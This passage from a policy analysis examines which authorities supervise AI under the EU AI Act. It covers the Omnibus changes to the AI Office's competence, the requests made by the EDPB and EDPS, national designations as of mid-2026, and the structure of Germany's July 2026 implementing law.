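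Even on the generous reading, the exception covers only tools that the police provide, and they buy many of theirs. Suppose a company trains its own general-purpose model, uses it to build a tool for judging the reliability of evidence, and sells the tool to a police force. The AI Office supervises the company, while the independent authority under Article 74(8) supervises only the police force's use of the tool. The AI Office belongs to the Commission and does not have the guarantees that Articles 41 to 44 require. The Omnibus therefore removes some of the independent supervision that the 2024 Act secured for such tools. Perhaps few police systems meet the conditions today, but the number could grow as companies build more products on their own models.

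In the CV example, if the software's maker built it on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office now supervises the maker and the national authority supervises the employer. Even if a government chose its DPA as market surveillance authority, the DPA would have no direct power under the Act over some of the largest AI companies, although it could still act against them under the GDPR.

The EDPB and the EDPS had commented on the proposal in Joint Opinion 1/2026. By then they no longer asked for DPAs to become the national AI supervisors. In the EDPB's announcement of 21 January 2026, Anu Talus, Jelinek's successor as chair, wanted DPAs to "maintain a central role" where AI systems process personal data and stressed cooperation with the AI Office and market surveillance authorities. *EDPB-EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, lists the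 detailed requests. The table compares the requests about supervision with the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted.

| Request in January 2026 | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| An article confirming that the EDPS, not the AI Office, supervises AI in the EU institutions | Only in recital 31, not in Article 75 |
| A clear limit on which general-purpose models bring a system under the AI Office | Partly: Article 75 covers systems whose model comes from the same company or group, with exceptions |
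| Assurance that national authorities can act if the AI Office does not | No: they can ask the AI Office to act, and it must reply within four months |
| Cooperation between the AI Office and DPAs on platform systems | Not expressly: Articles 75 to 75d do not mention DPAs |
| DPAs involved in EU-level sandboxes | Yes, where the systems process personal data |
| Observer status for the EDPB on the AI Board | No |
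| Faster access to documents for fundamental rights authorities, with DPAs' powers unaffected | Yes, in Article 77 |

The first row matters less than it may seem, because recital 31 clearly keeps the EDPS responsible for AI systems that EU institutions put into service or use, and courts use recitals to interpret a law. Article 74(9) also still names the EDPS as the institutions' market surveillance authority. But a recital cannot override an article, and Article 75 gives the AI Office "exclusive" competence without an exception for the institutions. A company that sells a chatbot to the Commission could use that wording to dispute the EDPS's authority over the chatbot.

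The AI Office's refusal in the third row is more serious. Under the new Article 75(2a), a national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach may send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate, through the country's single point of contact. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request but can decline it if it gives reasons. The national authority then cannot open its own case against the provider under the AI Act. A DPA could still use the GDPR, but that would not help if the problem is poor accuracy or missing documentation.

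The new Article 77 is better for DPAs because it extends their access beyond Annex III systems and covers information as well as documentation. Requests now go to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the company. DPAs also keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company for material directly.

Market surveillance and fundamental rights authorities must now also assist each other. Hajduk had criticised the lack of clear rules on when authorities must cooperate and what happens if they do not. The new duty partly addresses the first problem, but Article 77 still has no fixed deadline and no procedure for settling disagreements.

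The two bodies had mixed success with their other requests. Lawmakers still require providers to register Annex III systems they consider not to be high-risk, though with shorter entries. They allowed providers to use sensitive data to counter bias only where "strictly necessary". Recital 9 now calls this permission a legal basis, which should reduce the conflict between AI and data protection supervisors over bias testing. But lawmakers weakened the duty to train staff in AI, and they postponed the high-risk rules despite the two bodies' call to keep delays short.

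## Which national authorities have governments chosen?

In July 2024, shortly before the AI Act entered into force, the EDPB renewed its request under its new chair, Anu Talus. It turned to national governments because the choice now lay with them. According to heise online's *EU data protectionists want to take control of the AI regulation*, the Board asked them to make DPAs the market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes. It suggested that they do the same for other high-risk systems, especially in sectors where processing personal data is likely to harm people's rights. It also wanted DPAs to be the central contact point in each country. The Board's deputy chair, Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou, cited the DPAs' complete independence and understanding of AI risks.

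On policing, borders and justice, the Board asked for little more than Article 74(8) already required, which was that governments choose either a DPA or an equally independent body. Its suggestion about other high-risk systems went further, and would have covered software that ranks CVs or assesses welfare claims. In 2021 the Board had asked outright for DPAs to supervise these systems.

The Commission replied on 29 August 2024, at the request of its president, Ursula von der Leyen. Talus (2024) answered on 6 November in *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement*, addressed to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. She welcomed the office's interest in a coordinated approach and invited Sioli to the Board's plenary meeting in early December. She also invited the office to a technical meeting about an opinion on AI models that the Board was preparing, and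 offered to present the finished opinion to the AI Board in the first half of 2025. On the choice of supervisors, Talus asked only that the Commission take due account of Article 74(8). Her letter does not mention other high-risk systems or the contact point. The Act leaves both choices to governments, so the Commission could not have granted either request, but it could have recommended DPAs to them.

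### Late and uneven designations

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most were late. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, with data up to 23 July 2025, found that 13 countries had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. French ministries and agencies reportedly could not agree on who should get which powers. Luxembourg's bill was still before parliament, and an early election had delayed Germany.

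The study also examined the 14 national plans that were public by then. Most relied on existing institutions. Several gave DPAs a role, mainly in market surveillance, while others left them out. These were early signs at best, because the Bulgarian plan came from a minor party and the German one was an unofficial draft from before the election.

As of 17 June 2026, nine EU countries had named both their market surveillance and their notifying authorities, twelve had made partial progress and six had named none, according to a directory by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. The table sorts the 27 countries by the role the directory lists for each country's DPA.

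| Role of the DPA on 17 June 2026 | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Leads or jointly leads market surveillance | 2 | Luxembourg and the Netherlands (both drafts) |
| One of several market surveillance authorities | 3 | Denmark, Malta, Slovakia (draft) |
| No role listed, although the government has chosen or proposed other authorities | 16 | Including France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland and Spain |
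| No authorities chosen yet | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

No country had given its DPA a general role in a law already in force. Luxembourg's draft comes closest to the 2021 request because it would make the country's DPA both the main market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. The directory does not specify which systems the DPAs of Denmark, Malta and Slovakia supervise, so it is unclear whether any of them has only the Article 74(8) role.

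The five DPAs in the first two rows are a minimum. The directory omits some of the 15 existing bodies that Ireland has named as market surveillance authorities. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said at a press briefing of the Science Media Center in Germany that many countries leave the most sensitive fields to their DPAs. If so, several DPAs in the third row must have an Article 74(8) role. But Hacker's overview was rough. He said France gives everything to its DPA, whereas the French proposal in the directory makes the directorate for competition and consumer affairs the coordinator.

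Governments have most often chosen communications regulators. Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania and Slovenia have made theirs the main authority or the contact point, and the Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal, Romania and Sweden had announced or proposed the same by June 2026. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency and Hungary a minister. Poland's bill creates a new commission.

Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway on 1 September 2026. He classes 20 of them as spreading supervision over several bodies, eight as centralised and two as undefined. The groups are not clearly distinct. The centralised group includes the Netherlands, whose draft law provides for ten authorities, and Austria, which had appointed none by June. His total of 41 market surveillance authorities also looks low, since Ireland alone has 15.

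The Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that missed the deadline, as it points out on its page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

### The dispute in Germany

Germany has a federal data protection commissioner and 17 state authorities, one for each of its 16 states and a second in Bavaria. Before the EDPB's statement of July 2024, they had already asked, through their joint conference (the Datenschutzkonferenz), to enforce the AI Act. According to heise online, other experts preferred the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications, post, energy and railways, and wanted a separate federal authority for digital matters in the medium term. They thought only a federal body could supervise AI equally closely across the country.

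In 2025 the federal digital ministry drafted a law that made the Bundesnetzagentur the general AI supervisor. The ministry planned a new independent chamber inside the agency for the Article 74(8) systems. The Länder data protection authorities protested on 4 September 2025 in a joint press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025). They asked for less than the Datenschutzkonferenz had in 2024, writing that neither the Bundesnetzagentur nor the DPAs needed all the powers. They wanted to supervise the sensitive uses, and they objected that a federal agency could not constitutionally supervise the AI that Länder bodies use for their own tasks.

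Meike Kamp, the Berlin data protection commissioner, argued in the press release that the AI Act had already assigned the sensitive uses to DPAs, so German lawmakers had no say. This goes too far, because Article 74(8) has a second option. The Datenschutzkonferenz acknowledged that option in its opinion on the draft but read it narrowly. It saw a clear link to data protection supervision and pointed to countries that have a separate, fully independent data protection body. On that reading a telecoms regulator could not qualify, but the article contains no such restriction.

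The government made this choice mainly because it wanted companies to have a single place to go, and because it thought that DPAs focus mostly on fundamental rights and have no experience of regulating products. The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of German AI companies, supported the chamber because it expected uniform enforcement and more legal certainty. The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder governments, wanted to centralise even more. In its opinion of 27 March 2026 (*Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, Bundestag, 2026), it asked that the Bundesnetzagentur also supervise AI in products that other authorities already check.

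Hacker saw merit in the first reason. He said that France has a single national DPA, while giving the work to Germany's federal and Länder authorities would fragment supervision considerably. But he thought the chamber might breach EU law and warned of infringement proceedings. He also thought that supervising the police differs from supervising companies, because police forces and prosecutors rarely develop leading AI systems. The main question is how they use these systems, and that calls for a close check on fundamental rights.

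This weakens the government's second reason in the area where the DPAs made their claim, because experience with product rules matters less when an authority has to judge how a police force uses a finished system.

The federal commissioner made a related point before a Bundestag hearing on 23 March 2026. The BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) called the government's description of DPAs a problematic generalisation that overlooked the AI Act's own use of independent data protection supervision as its benchmark for the most sensitive uses. The commissioner did not ask the Bundestag to replace the chamber with a DPA, and most of the statement is about cooperation between the two kinds of authority.

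It relies on a judgment of 4 July 2023 by the Court of Justice of the EU in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. The court held that an authority from another field must consult the responsible DPA and cooperate with it in good faith when its own case requires it to examine data protection law. The commissioner proposed to turn this duty into a procedure. DPAs would write binding guidelines for market surveillance authorities to apply in simple cases. In complex cases, those authorities would have to obtain the DPA's assessment and take it into account. The commissioner also wanted the law to make clear that DPAs interpret Article 10(5), on sensitive data in bias tests. For the CV-ranking company, this would settle whose view of its bias test counts, without moving all supervision to a DPA.

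### The German law of July 2026

In the Bundestag's lead committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The Bundestag passed it on 11 June and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). An attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The Federal Law Gazette published the law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on 28 July, and it entered into force the next day.

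| AI system | Supervisor under the German law |
|---|---|
| AI in products that already have a supervisor | That product's existing authority |
| Systems directly connected with regulated financial services | Mainly BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
| Article 74(8) systems, except where Länder bodies provide or use them | The independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Any system that a public body of a Land provides or uses | An authority determined by the law of that Land |
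| Systems that media companies use for journalism or advertising | An authority determined by Land law |
| Most others, including CV-ranking software | The Bundesnetzagentur |

The rule for Länder bodies gives the DPAs much of what they wanted on the constitutional question. It also matters a great deal for policing, because most German police officers work for a Land. If the Federal Police and the Hamburg police use the same face recognition software, the chamber supervises the Federal Police, while Hamburg decides who supervises its own force. Under Article 74(8), Hamburg must choose its DPA or an equally independent body. The Länder DPAs could therefore end up supervising most police AI in Germany.

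For policing, the law thus gives up much of the uniformity that the government had used to justify the chamber. The Bundestag's own resolution calls a one-stop shop a goal that Germany should keep pursuing within its federal system. The official cost review by the Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026) also shows how much work stays with the Länder, putting the draft's yearly cost at €33.1 million for them and €15.9 million for the federal government.

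The chamber's three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. The law requires the chamber to act completely independently and forbids it to seek or accept instructions. When agency staff work for the chamber, they answer only to its members. The chamber must report to the Bundestag each year, starting with a report on 2026.

These rules closely follow the Law Enforcement Directive's ban on outside influence, but the chamber's design is harder to reconcile with other conditions. The chamber uses the Bundesnetzagentur's staff and funds, although the directive requires an authority to have its own staff and a separate public budget. Its members also run the agency, which has a legal duty to promote AI innovation that could conflict with their duties as independent supervisors. The law sets no term of office for them and does not regulate their dismissal, so their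 protection depends on the rules for the agency's leadership. The government can reasonably argue that Article 74(8) allows a body other than a DPA, but its case that this chamber meets all the conditions is weaker. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question if the Commission brought proceedings.

The chamber's powers over the police are also limited. It may not examine whether the legal requirements for ordering biometric identification were met, or how the police used the system in an individual case. This leaves a gap in AI supervision where the EDPB and the EDPS had wanted continuing control in 2021, although DPAs can still act under data protection law. Before taking measures, any supervisor of a public body must give that body's superior authority a chance to comment. The supervisor may skip this step in urgent cases, unless the body is a law enforcement authority. It also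 cannot fine public bodies. The rules on comments and fines would have bound a DPA in the same role.

Outside the Article 74(8) systems, the law makes an exception for federal tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of them is breaking the AI Act with a system for administering taxes, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. If the two do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. The ministry may therefore end up judging AI in its own administration, which is hard to reconcile with the impartiality that Article 70 requires.

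Data protection authorities (DPAs) keep a supporting role in Germany. Market surveillance authorities must involve them whenever a case concerns their responsibilities, and the responsible DPA assesses the use of personal data in the Bundesnetzagentur's regulatory sandbox. The Bundestag did not adopt the federal commissioner's binding guidelines or the clarification on Article 10(5). It added two evaluations of the new structure, after no more than 18 months and three years, and the government must include the DPAs in both.

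### The Netherlands, Spain and Austria

The Dutch government published a draft law in April 2026 that would give the DPA a much larger role. Ten authorities, including the financial supervisors, would share market surveillance and act as notifying authorities. The DPA would coordinate them together with the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure, which would be the single point of contact. The two had earlier jointly recommended an integrated approach. The DPA would lead without supervising everything, and could rely on the inspectorate's technical knowledge. But companies would still face several authorities, and the plan was still a draft in June 2026.

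Spain set up the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA) in 2023, before the AI Act was final. AESIA is an autonomous agency of the ministry for digital transformation. The Future of Life Institute lists it as a market surveillance authority, alongside sectoral authorities, and as the single point of contact. The European Commission's undated list marks its designation as awaiting final adoption. That list may be out of date, since it marks Slovenia's authority the same way, although the Slovenian law appointing that authority entered into force in November 2025. A new agency can recruit for AI from the start, and its staff do not also have to handle GDPR complaints. But AESIA's link to a ministry makes it a doubtful candidate to supervise the Article 74(8) systems, whose supervisor must be independent.

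Austria, where Jelinek headed the data protection authority (DSB) until the end of 2023, had not appointed any market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026. Its broadcasting and telecoms regulator runs an AI Service Desk, which helps companies and public bodies prepare for the Act. A government package of measures from 2023 indicated that the desk would eventually become a market surveillance authority. In its March 2026 activity report, the DSB lists Article 74(8) among its tasks and describes extensive preparations for its new duties. If both take on these roles, the telecoms regulator will supervise the CV-ranking software and the DSB will supervise AI used by the police.
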